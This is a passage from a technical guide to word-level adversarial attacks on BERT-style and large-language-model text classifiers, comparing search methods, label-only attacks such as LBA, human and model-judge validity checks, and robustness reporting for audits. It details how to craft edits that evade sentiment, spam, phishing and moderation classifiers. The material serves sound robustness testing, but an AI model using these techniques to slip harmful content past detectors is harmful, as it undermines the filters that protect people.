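Rare words cause another problem, because BERT splits them into several tokens. With $K$ proposals for each of $t$ tokens, there are $K^t$ possible combinations. BERT-Attack has the masked language model score these for fluency and keeps the best $K$. Some combinations aren't words. In a review that Fang and colleagues print, BERT-Attack turned "enamored" into "enamoted" and "insufferable" into "insuffoure".

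BAE masks a word before generating candidate replacements for it, so it has to run the masked language model again for each position. In TextAttack's version, the search is otherwise the same as TextFooler's, which ranks the words once and then replaces them greedily. The extra runs use the attacker's own model, so they don't count as queries. Query counts measure the load on the tested model and can understate the total computing time.

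Li and colleagues report 454 queries per IMDB review for BERT-Attack, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. The three attacks used different candidate words and rules, so the figures don't show which search is best.

### Keeping several versions in play

A greedy search can miss a pair of changes that work well together if neither looks promising alone. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly altered texts at once. In each round, it tries every permitted replacement at every position in each kept text, then keeps the best $b$ results, where $b$ is the beam width. With a width of one, this is a greedy search without a ranking. In the restaurant review, that search would start with "amicable", the single change that lowers the confidence most, and would find an error after about 40 queries.

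The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues is modeled on natural selection. It starts with 60 copies of the text and changes one randomly chosen word in each, using the most damaging replacement it can find. In each later round, it keeps the best copy and makes the others by combining words from two parent texts, choosing more successful parents more often. In the restaurant review, one parent might supply "salvaged" and the other "genial". The attack then changes one more word in each new text. It stops when a copy fools the model or after 20 rounds.

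Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, which also moves a population of texts through the allowed set. The search changes each text at random, favouring damaging changes, and then copies in words from the best version found so far along that text's own path and the best version found by any member of the swarm. Yoo and colleagues again used 60 texts and up to 20 rounds.

These searches often produce the same text more than once, so storing the model's outputs saves time. According to Morris and colleagues, this alone made the genetic attack run five times faster in TextAttack.

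### Estimating the effect of a swap from gradients

With access to the model's weights, an attacker can estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. *HotFlip* does this with the model's loss $J$, which rises as the confidence in the correct label falls. It represents each word as a vector with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at the word's own entry. Swapping word $a$ for word $b$ at position $i$ moves the 1 from one entry to the other, so the estimated change in loss is

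$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = (e_b - e_a)^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} J,$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two words' embeddings and $\nabla_{e_i} J$ is the gradient of the loss at that position. The attack runs the model forward once to get the loss and backward once to get the gradient. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives estimates for about 600,000 swaps. *HotFlip* combines them with a beam search that computes new gradients after each change.

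The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. That works for a small step, but word embeddings are far apart, so the true change in loss can be quite different. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes a variant, HotFlip+, that runs the model on promising swaps to check their real effect, which makes the attack more accurate but slower.

*HotFlip* attacks word-level models by swapping a word only for one with a similar vector and the same part of speech, a rule *OutFlip* (2021) also adopts. Under these restrictions, *HotFlip* found adversarial examples for only 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. One of them replaced "good" with "terrific" in "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse". The strict rules, errors in the estimate or both may explain the low figure.

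Instead of deleting words to rank them, as TextFooler does, an attacker can rank them by the size of the gradient at each position and then try replacements with ordinary queries. Yoo and colleagues found that this saved queries but rarely improved the success rate. In 12 of 15 comparisons, ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with an unknown-word marker did as well or better. An attacker who can see confidence scores therefore gains little from also having the weights.

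### The searches under the same rules

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack, but either a better search or looser rules could explain the difference. To separate the two effects, Morris and colleagues ran both searches on 1,000 MR reviews against the same BERT classifier, first under TextFooler's rules and then under the strict rules of TFAdjusted.

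| Rules | Search | Success rate | Queries per review | Words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFAdjusted (strict) | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 | 11.1% |
| TFAdjusted (strict) | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 | 11.0% |
| TextFooler (loose) | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 | 18.9% |
| TextFooler (loose) | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 | 17.2% |

The genetic search did better than TextFooler under both sets of rules, so TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser rules. But the gain was only one to four points, and it took 42 to 164 times as many queries. Under the strict rules, the tester would need about 4.4 million queries instead of 27,000 to find errors on 14 more reviews. Even the four-point gain is uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere reports a success rate of 86.6% for TextFooler on MR, 4.5 points below the 91.1% here.

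Yoo and colleagues compared more search methods, again holding the rules fixed. The table shows some of their results for BERT with replacements from WordNet. MR reviews average about 20 words and Yelp reviews about 150. In the growth column, $g$ is the number of rounds and $p$ is the population size. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search | Queries grow with | MR success | MR queries | Yelp success | Yelp queries |
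| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, random order | $NM$ | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, ranked by gradient | $NM$ | 53.4% | 24 | 53.7% | 94 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | $NM$ | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | $NM$ | 58.2% | 71 | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy, no ranking | $N^2M$ | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8 | $bN^2M$ | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
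| Genetic | $gpM$ | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | $gpNM$ | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Here the genetic search beat deletion ranking on MR by almost 12 points, far more than in the comparison by Morris and colleagues. With replacements from HowNet, the gap was 26 points. The allowed set probably explains the difference. Under very strict rules, few reviews have any version that fools the model, so a better search can find few more, while under very loose rules almost any search succeeds. A better search helps most between these extremes, where an audit using a quick greedy search can miss many failures.

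Beam search still looks like a better choice than the genetic attack. In 15 comparisons with a beam of width 8, the genetic attack used more queries in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm did 1.2% better than beam search on average, but it needed about six times as many queries. Beam search also changed the fewest words. In the Yelp experiment above, it changed 4.5% of the words in a review, compared with 9.4% for deletion ranking and 9.7% for particle swarm.

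Ranking words can use more queries than it saves when texts are very short. On SNLI, whose sentences average eight words, a greedy search needed 7 queries without ranking and 22 with deletion ranking, under the strictest rules for replacing words. So few replacements passed the filters that trying them all took fewer queries than deleting each word in turn.

### When the model returns only a label

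Many online services return a label without the confidence score that most of these methods need to guide their search. In the restaurant review, every deletion would return "positive", so TextFooler couldn't measure whether "saved" or "soup" had more effect on the model's confidence.

Label-only (or hard-label) attacks work in the opposite direction, first making enough changes to flip the label and then undoing as many as they can. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) introduced HLA, which picks 30% of the positions at random and puts random synonyms there until the label flips. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that bring the text closest to its original meaning. A genetic search improves the result further, but maintaining its population of candidate texts takes many queries, and later attacks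 tried to reduce the number.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, designed their attack for budgets of 50 to 150 queries per MR review. They argue that earlier attacks waste queries by settling one position at a time and never returning to it. LBA starts from HLA's random flip, then repeatedly picks one of the changed positions and proposes another synonym for it. Before running the tested model, it gives the proposed text $x'$ a score

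$$\pi(x') = A(x') \cdot Q(x').$$

$A$ is higher for positions where changes have often flipped the label earlier in the attack. $Q$ measures quality, with a weight of 0.50 on undoing changes, 0.25 on sentence similarity, and the rest on grammar and fluency. LBA compares the proposal with the current text $x^*$ by computing

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\, g(x' \mid x^*)}\right),$$

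where $g$ depends on how similar each text is to the original. It accepts the proposal if $\alpha$ exceeds a randomly drawn threshold, so a weaker proposal sometimes gets through and the search can leave a dead end. Only accepted proposals cost a query. Whenever one of them fools the model, LBA tries to restore more of the original words.

Guo and colleagues tested all the label-only attacks with the same random starting procedure. That step determines whether an attack finds an error at all, so every method had the same success rate (90.7% on MR with 50 queries against BERT). The methods differed in how many words they changed. With 50 queries, LBA changed 14.0% of the words and the next best attack changed 21.6%. With 150 queries, the figures were 12.1% and 14.4%. The gap was wider on Yelp, where LBA changed 8.2% of the words with 200 queries and the next best attack changed 17.2%.

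LBA also worked on language models used as classifiers. With 50 queries per MR review, it succeeded on 96.6% of reviews against Vicuna, 89.6% against LLaMA 2 and 71.7% against a March 2025 version of GPT-4o mini. All three models are far older than today's leading models.

With the same 50 queries, TextFooler succeeded on only 13.7% of the reviews against BERT, even though it had access to confidence scores. TextFooler uses about 20 of its queries for the ranking and rejects replacements that lower sentence similarity too much, while the random start checks only the part of speech. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that hiding the scores makes a model easier to attack.

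The altered texts show the effect of the looser rules. In one restaurant review, LBA replaced "notch" with "buttocks" in a description of the service as "almost always top notch". Ten volunteers labelled examples that LBA had made with budgets of 100 queries per review on MR and 700 on IMDB. Their labels matched the original sentiment 70.4% of the time on MR and 90.6% on IMDB. On both datasets, the labels matched less often for the other label-only attacks.

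### Choosing a search

The tester should first check whether the model returns only a label. If it does, LBA is a good choice when the tester can make few queries, and someone should read the altered texts before counting them as errors.

If the model returns confidence scores, the choice of search method depends mostly on the length of the text. For a sentence or two, Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search, which took about 300 queries per MR review in the table above. For anything longer than a few sentences, they recommend a greedy search with a ranking, which took a few hundred queries per Yelp review. A tester who can run 10,000 queries or more per text can also use beam search or particle swarm on long texts.

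With access to the model's weights, an attack can rank words by gradient. This ranking is most useful when someone needs many thousands of examples quickly, as in retraining, where the A2T attack uses it to reduce computation.

For an audit, the tester can run a ranked greedy search on every text, then run a wide beam search, which takes more computation, only on the texts where the greedy search found no change that breaks the model.

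## Checking that the changed text keeps its meaning

Some altered texts pass all of an attack's filters and change the model's answer because their meaning has changed. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's answer went from positive to negative. Many readers would also judge the altered review to be negative. Automatic thresholds let such texts through, so people need to read at least a sample of the altered texts before the tester counts them as errors.

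### What to ask the readers

To check whether an example is valid, the tester shows a reader only the altered text and asks for its label, which is the same task the model performs. A reader who has already seen the original knows the expected label and may interpret the altered text to fit it.

A text can change its meaning and keep its label, so checking the meaning is a stricter test than checking the label, and readers need both versions to do it. Testers check whether a text looks altered by mixing altered and ordinary texts and asking readers to tell them apart. When Morris and colleagues did this with short film reviews, guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Readers were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's output and 58.8% with output from TFAdjusted, which has stricter rules.

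Researchers have often asked readers how "similar" the original and changed texts are. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) give the example of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", which differs by one character from the same question about 24 = 3p, but the answers are 12 and 8.

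Morris and colleagues therefore asked in their own survey whether the changes preserved the meaning, and they propose requiring an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged less than that, and those from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

### How 378 readers judged nine attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 adults. They recruited about half through a paid survey platform and the rest through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. By their count, the papers that introduced TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack had each relied on two or three human judges.

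They ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and MR reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. The attacks produced 25,283 successful examples. Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, and never saw two versions of the same text. For each text, the participant chose a label, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants later saw four more altered texts beside their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

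| Attack | Given the correct label | Called computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA (faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
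| IGA (improved genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Readers mislabeled 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. Error rates for the four attacks at the bottom of the list did not differ significantly from the rate for unaltered text, while those for the other five did.

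With two labels to choose from, 55.4% is barely better than guessing. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all take their replacements from a masked language model, which can propose antonyms, and their examples all did badly. Examples from TextFooler and FGA, which use counter-fitted vectors, kept the label far more often.

Text that reads well may still have the wrong label. Readers suspected BAE's texts less often than TextFooler's, although BAE changed the sentiment far more often. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label, presumably because one word is enough to reverse a short review. However, changing more words made the texts look more suspicious and their meaning less clear.

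Readers with professional-level English were better at spotting altered texts than native speakers or people with limited English, but proficiency made no difference to the labels readers assigned. A tester who only needs labels can therefore recruit readers with a wide range of English proficiency.

Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled lightly and heavily altered texts evenly. Attacks don't usually produce such an even mix, so the suspicion rates in an ordinary audit could be quite different. All the texts were short, and sentiment was the only task.

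### When people write the examples

Perhaps so many machine-made examples fail because the attacks are clumsy, and a person could do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, with 43 online workers and 170 IMDB reviews. The target was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that labelled 93.8% of test reviews correctly.

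The workers could replace words but not add or remove any. After each round of changes, they saw the model's new confidence, and the screen coloured each word by its influence on the prediction. The workers fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they could use any words, but on only 48.8% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Academic researchers who worked on language processing did worse.

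Separate groups of readers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results, along with those of four automatic attacks on the same reviews. The query counts below are averages over the successful examples that kept their sentiment.

| Source of the examples | Attack success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| FGA | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
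| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The workers had instructions to preserve the sentiment, but in two out of five successful examples they changed it. They probably watched the confidence score and drifted towards words that actually made the review more positive or more negative. Whatever the reason, someone other than the writer should check that each example keeps its meaning.

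People needed very few queries, but the comparison overstates their efficiency. Mozes and colleagues did not count the extra runs of the model, roughly one per word, needed to colour the text on participants' screens. They found no significant difference in naturalness between the successful human examples and those from any automatic attack. But only about 50 human examples had both fooled the model and kept their sentiment, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

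TextFooler's 93% differs from the poor ratings that Morris and colleagues collected because the two groups asked different questions. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reversed the sentence's meaning. The rest of the review was so damning that readers of the whole altered text still gave it the most negative score available, so its label stayed the same.

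Length probably also explains why BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of cases here but only 55.4% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose texts had at most 50 words. In a long review, many unchanged sentences still convey the original sentiment. With LBA, Guo and colleagues' volunteers also agreed with the original label much more often on IMDB than on the one-sentence MR reviews. A validity rate measured on long texts is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on short ones.

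### When it matters that a text looks natural

A classifier may process text that nobody ever reads. For example, if a program alone ranks documents in search results, an odd word can change a document's position without making anyone suspicious. In such cases, a tester may have little reason to throw out examples just because they look strange.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that researchers have mixed up several uses of adversarial examples, including security testing, evaluation and data augmentation. They want security research to use tasks that real attackers care about and to start from the goals of those attackers, who won't spend effort making a change invisible if they don't need to.

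Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that spam, phishing, hate speech and fake news all have to work on a human reader. They cite a fake news story that got past a detector after an attack inserted names such as "Donald Hobo". Few readers would have believed the story. They accept that human judgement matters less for a system that neither involves nor affects people.

Both positions seem right for different cases. A phishing email has to look genuine, so a tester should discard examples that readers find suspicious. But a moderation filter has failed if it misses an insult with an odd synonym in it, because the text is still insulting.

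The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts invalid words and broken syntax in text used to retrain a model to be more robust. The changed text must still fit its original label, even if no one reads it.

### Language models as judges

Human readers are too slow to check the thousands of candidates an attack can produce, so since 2025 several research groups have used a large language model to decide whether two texts have the same meaning. These groups mostly study attacks that rewrite whole sentences, but word-level attacks require the same judgment.

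A language model can catch reversals of meaning that vector comparisons miss. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) compares a sentence calling a project a complete success with one calling it a complete failure. BERTScore, which compares texts through BERT's word vectors, gave the pair 0.96 out of 1, and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder gave it 0.82. GPT-4o, asked to rate the similarity from 1 to 10, gave it 1.

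Liang and colleagues rewrite multiple-choice questions so that a language model answers them wrongly. They set stricter conditions for their judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which had to confirm that the original and rewritten questions implied each other, that the rewrite added nothing and omitted nothing essential, and that the meaning and correct answer were unchanged. They gave the judge the correct answer to make this easier.

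They compared its decisions with those of two people, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A $\kappa$ of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The judge agreed with the first person on 86.5% of pairs, compared with about 49% expected by chance, so $\kappa$ was 0.735. With the second person, $\kappa$ was 0.629.

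Whenever the judge disagreed with either person, it had accepted a pair that the person rejected. The first person rejected 23% of the pairs the judge accepted, and the second rejected 32%. Liang and colleagues also report no equivalence errors in their finished attacks, but they measured this with the same judge that had filtered the attacks, so a result of zero was almost guaranteed. A search that continues until the judge accepts a pair may even favor pairs that the judge accepts by mistake.

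In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) compared another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with two people on 150 random examples. The judge's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, about the same as the 0.634 between the two people. Some of the disagreement evidently arises because "equivalent" has no sharp boundary. The two people still rejected 19% and 11% of the pairs the judge had accepted.

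The judge was far stricter than a cosine filter. Sharma and colleagues ran a word-swapping attack on two small models at six similarity thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99. In every setting, the judge rejected most of the apparent successes, between 60% and 100%. The percentages suggest only 12 to 15 questions per setting, so the exact values mean little. The judge may still miss some bad rewrites. One attack they print changed "the total number of shares" in a question to "the total number per share", which no longer makes sense when asking how many shares exist.

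Sultana and colleagues found other failures when they read their own results. They had used language models to disguise spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news:

- Llama 3 70B, as judge, gave high similarity scores to short texts that kept only fragments of the original.
- The rewritten insults were often milder, which leaves it unclear whether "toxic" is still the correct label.
- Some rewritten news items contained invented scenarios and still scored as similar.

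In one example, a false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee became a claim that he had "supported" it. The two are close in meaning, but someone would have to check the facts again before calling the second one false. A language model asked whether the two claims are similar may, much like a person, say yes and miss that the label could have changed. It is better to have the model label the altered text on its own, and then ask separately whether any of the meaning has changed.

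### A protocol for checking a sample

The sample should be random and drawn separately for each attack, since validity ranged from 55% to 88% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. If a share $v$ of $n$ sampled texts is valid, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{n}}.$$

With $v$ at 80%, this is 8 points for 100 texts, 5.5 for 200 and 4 for 400. About 200 texts per attack is a reasonable target. More ratings of the same texts make each verdict more reliable but don't increase $n$.

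Three raters per text are enough for a two-way label, and an odd number prevents ties. If each rater is right 88.78% of the time, as on the unaltered reviews above, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 96.5% of the time. In practice, raters tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous texts, so the gain will be smaller. None of the raters should have helped produce the examples.

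Half of the texts shown to raters should be unaltered. Without these controls, the tester can't tell whether the attack changed a text's meaning or the raters simply disagree with the dataset's labels, or know how often raters suspect that unaltered text has been changed. The best controls are the originals of the sampled texts, shown to different raters, because texts that can be attacked successfully may have been ambiguous from the start. A couple of questions with obvious answers will identify raters who aren't reading.

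Each rater should label the altered text before seeing any original. If the audit's purpose requires it, the rater then says whether the text looks altered, and only after that compares the two versions for meaning. Three raters labelling 200 altered texts and 200 controls would produce 1,200 labels, which would cost £60 before fees at the rate Mozes and colleagues paid (£1.50 for 30 ratings).

Raters also need a "can't tell" option. Mozes and colleagues dropped 80 texts whose average sentiment rating fell at the exact midpoint of the scale, so their validity rate excludes the doubtful cases. It is safer to count a text as valid only if a majority gives it the original label, and to report undecided texts separately. If raters disagree much more about the altered texts than about the originals, the attack has probably made the texts ambiguous without changing their label.

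A language model can extend the check to examples that nobody has time to read. The tester first runs the model on texts that people have already judged, and reports what share of the examples it accepts were rejected by most of the human readers. The tester has to measure this error rate on their own task and attack, because the model judges described here were checked on questions, and a model that judges exam questions well may do worse on insults or film reviews.

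## Measuring robustness and reporting an audit

Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 labelled texts and the model gets 920 right. An attack then makes the model err on 322 of the 920 and fails on the other 598. It skips the 80 texts that the model already got wrong. The usual measures come from these counts, but not all have the same denominator.

| Measure | How to compute it | In this audit |
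| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | Texts right before the attack ÷ all texts | 920 / 1,000 = 92.0% |
| Attack success rate | Texts the attack breaks ÷ texts right before the attack | 322 / 920 = 35.0% |
| After-attack accuracy | Texts still right after the attack ÷ all texts | 598 / 1,000 = 59.8% |
| Share of words changed | Changed words ÷ words in the text, averaged over the broken texts | say 9% |
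| Queries per success | Queries in successful searches ÷ broken texts | say 48,300 / 322 = 150 |

If $A$ is the clean accuracy and $s$ the attack success rate, the after-attack accuracy is $A(1-s)$, which here is 0.92 × 0.65 = 0.598. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives a short algorithm that counts successes, failures and skipped texts. Readers can recompute the first three measures from those counts.

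Ranking models by attack success rate alone can put them in the wrong order. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports results for several classifiers on the same 498 emails under TextBugger, an attack that mostly alters characters. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against one classifier and 73.8% against another. But the first classifier had been right on only 47.4% of the emails before the attack, compared with 91.2% for the second. After the attack, the first was right on 21.7% and the second on 23.9%, so the second was still slightly more accurate even though the attack succeeded against it more often.

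The average share of words changed covers only the texts where the attack succeeded. A robust model may fail only on texts where one swap is enough, which would make its average lower than a weak model's.

Query counts are even easier to misread. The algorithm in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* averages over successful searches, while *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, averages over all completed searches. Failed searches tend to be long because the attack works through its whole list before stopping. If the 598 failed searches here took 410 queries each, the attack used 293,480 queries in total. Successful searches averaged 150 queries and all searches averaged 319, but the attack used 911 queries for each model error it found, counting those from failed searches. The last figure is the one to use when budgeting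 for an audit.

### Sampling error

The margin-of-error formula for raters' verdicts also works for the success rate. With 322 successes in 920 attacks, it gives 35.0% ± 3.1 points at 95% confidence. For the after-attack accuracy, $n$ is 1,000 and the margin is 3.0 points. If two models are audited on separate samples of this size, the attack success rates have to differ by about 4.4 points before the difference is clearly more than chance. Attacking both models on the same texts and comparing the results text by text usually narrows that margin.

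The formula assumes that the texts are independent. If the 1,000 texts are chatbot replies from only 50 conversations, replies from the same conversation tend to fail together, and the true margin is wider than the formula gives. In *New Report*, an announcement of statistical guidance, the US standards institute NIST warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions or give the wrong uncertainty.

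### Removing the invalid failures

Some of the 322 altered texts will no longer mean the same as the originals. Suppose raters read a random 200 of them and accept 144, or 72%, as valid. At that rate, about 232 of the 322 are valid failures. The corrected success rate is 232 / 920 = 25.2%, and the corrected after-attack accuracy is 688 / 1,000 = 68.8%.

The corrected rate carries two sampling errors, one from the choice of texts and one from the choice of failures to read. With a share $v$ of $m$ sampled failures accepted, the margin is

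$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{v^2 s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{s^2 v(1-v)}{m}},$$

which comes to 3.1 points here. Reading the remaining 122 failures would narrow it only to 2.8.

Even after this correction, 25.2% is a lower bound. An attack stops at the first version of a text that fools the model, so when raters reject that version as unfair, the tester doesn't know whether a fair change to the same text would also have worked. The corrected figure counts all of these texts as having survived, which is the most favourable assumption for the model.

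The tester can raise the lower bound by restarting the search on the 56 texts whose examples the raters rejected and banning the replacements that caused the rejections. If the second search finds valid examples for 16 of them, the valid share rises to 160 of 200 and the corrected success rate to 28.0%. The true share of texts with valid adversarial examples could even exceed the original 35.0%, since the attack may have missed some among the 598 texts it failed to break. An upper bound requires a proof, and certified accuracy is based on one.

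### Combining several attacks

A tester who runs more than one attack should count a text as broken if any of them breaks it. For $N$ texts and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\text{combined after-attack accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\right],$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the text that the attack returns, which is the original if the attack skipped it or failed. The bracket equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so one successful attack is enough to bring a text's score to 0.

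If a second attack under the same rules breaks 280 of the 920 texts, including 190 of the 322 that the first attack broke, the two attacks together break 322 + 280 − 190 = 412. The combined success rate is 44.8%, and the after-attack accuracy is 50.8%, compared with 59.8% for the first attack alone.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this text-by-text count over a separate figure for each attack, partly because it avoids verdicts such as "A is better against one attack and B against another". *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) shows how badly separate figures can mislead. If each of ten attacks breaks a different tenth of the texts, the error rate for each attack is only 10%, but an attacker who can choose among the ten can break every text.

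Averaging accuracy over attacks also overstates robustness against an attacker who can choose the strongest one. Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on an LSTM sentiment classifier with a clean accuracy of 77.3%. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under HotFlip and 2.2% under TextFooler, and averaged 35% over all five. An attacker who could choose among them would reduce it to 2.2% or less. The attacks follow different rules, though, and TextFooler's are loose, so part of that gap probably comes from invalid examples.

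The tester should keep the output of every attack, because a text has a valid failure if raters accept any one of its altered versions. A second attack can therefore raise the lower bound on valid failures without breaking any new texts, if raters accept its version of a text after rejecting the first attack's version.

Some large language models give different answers to the same request, so an attack can appear to succeed by chance. Suppose a model answers a borderline text wrongly 2% of the time, whatever the wording. An attack that makes 50 queries has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer and reporting a success, even if its changes had no effect. Rerunning each apparent success several times, alongside the unchanged original, catches most of these cases.

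*DecisionRobust* addresses the problem with two baselines, repeating the identical request and using ordinary paraphrases. In all 16 groups of texts, the combined attacks caused more errors than repetition. They also caused more errors than paraphrasing in every group when the count included only altered texts that kept their label.

### Plotting success against the query budget

A single success rate depends on how long the attacker kept trying. If the software records the query at which each text first broke, the tester can work out the success rate for any smaller budget from the same run. In the worked audit the record might look like this:

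| Queries allowed per text | Texts broken | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 110 | 12.0% |
| 100 | 193 | 21.0% |
| 250 | 276 | 30.0% |
| 500 | 313 | 34.0% |
| 1,000 | 322 | 35.0% |

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots accuracy against the number of queries for image classifiers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues for curves in general because a result at one setting may not reflect how an attack or a defence behaves at others. For text, the horizontal axis could also show the maximum number of words the attack may change.

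If an online service blocks accounts after 100 suspicious requests, its owner should look at the 21.0%. A curve that is still climbing at the right-hand edge means the tester stopped too early. A flat one, like this one after 500 queries, means only that this search has run out of ideas, and a better search might break more texts. (Attacks that plan around a fixed budget need a separate run for each point.)

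Unequal budgets also make comparisons between published results unreliable, a problem raised in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). The genetic attack introduced in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) lowered accuracy further than BAE, but it used nearly twice the queries and changed the text slightly more. The paper argues that in an offline audit of a high-stakes system, finding the failures matters more than limiting queries. That seems right, provided the tester checks the texts afterwards.

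### When the attack finds nothing

With zero failures, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, which is plainly wrong. The tester can ask instead how high the true failure rate $p$ could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in $n$ attempts:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 920 attacks produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.33%, with 95% confidence. If only 50 attacks are run and none produces a failure, the upper limit is 5.8%. To claim a rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 texts with no failures.

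This bound applies only to one attack, under one set of rules, on texts from the same source. It doesn't limit how many texts have a harmful version somewhere in the allowed set. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. They applied a few fixed edits to a small set of spam messages, such as changing "network customer" to "netw0rk cust0mer" and adding a polite closing phrase. No message got past the filter. They call this a controlled test rather than an automated attack because it didn't search for edits that would work. Had they used ten messages, the true failure rate for those edits could still have been 26%. In an attack that does search, zero failures can also mean that the model's confidence scores were too extreme to guide the search.

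### Where the failures fall

An overall success rate can hide a class on which the model is much less robust. Suppose the worked audit tested the bank's classifier for financial advice, and 184 of the 920 texts contained advice. If the attack succeeded on 110 of those and on 212 of the other 736, its success rate was 59.8% on advice and 28.8% on everything else. The bank cares mostly about the first rate, which has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 184 texts.

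Clean accuracy should also be reported for each class. Hummel and colleagues' spam filter classified 98.75% of messages correctly but caught only 92.96% of the spam. The missed spam had little effect on overall accuracy because only 71 of the 558 test messages were spam.

Testers sometimes attack only the class that a cheat would want to disguise. Shill (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, objects to earlier evaluations of AI-text detectors that altered only the machine-written texts. People's own writing also gets altered, for instance by grammar checkers. When Shill attacked both classes, gains that earlier evaluations had reported for the detectors disappeared, and in the worst case a detector misclassified every altered human text. False accusations were concentrated in short texts, so results can also be split by text length.

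Splitting by topic works the same way, but the groups soon become small. If the attack broke 10 of 20 replies about pensions, the margin of error is 22 percentage points. A tester who looks at 20 topics should also expect about one to fall outside its 95% interval by chance, so a topic that looks bad should be retested on a fresh batch of texts before anyone acts on the result.

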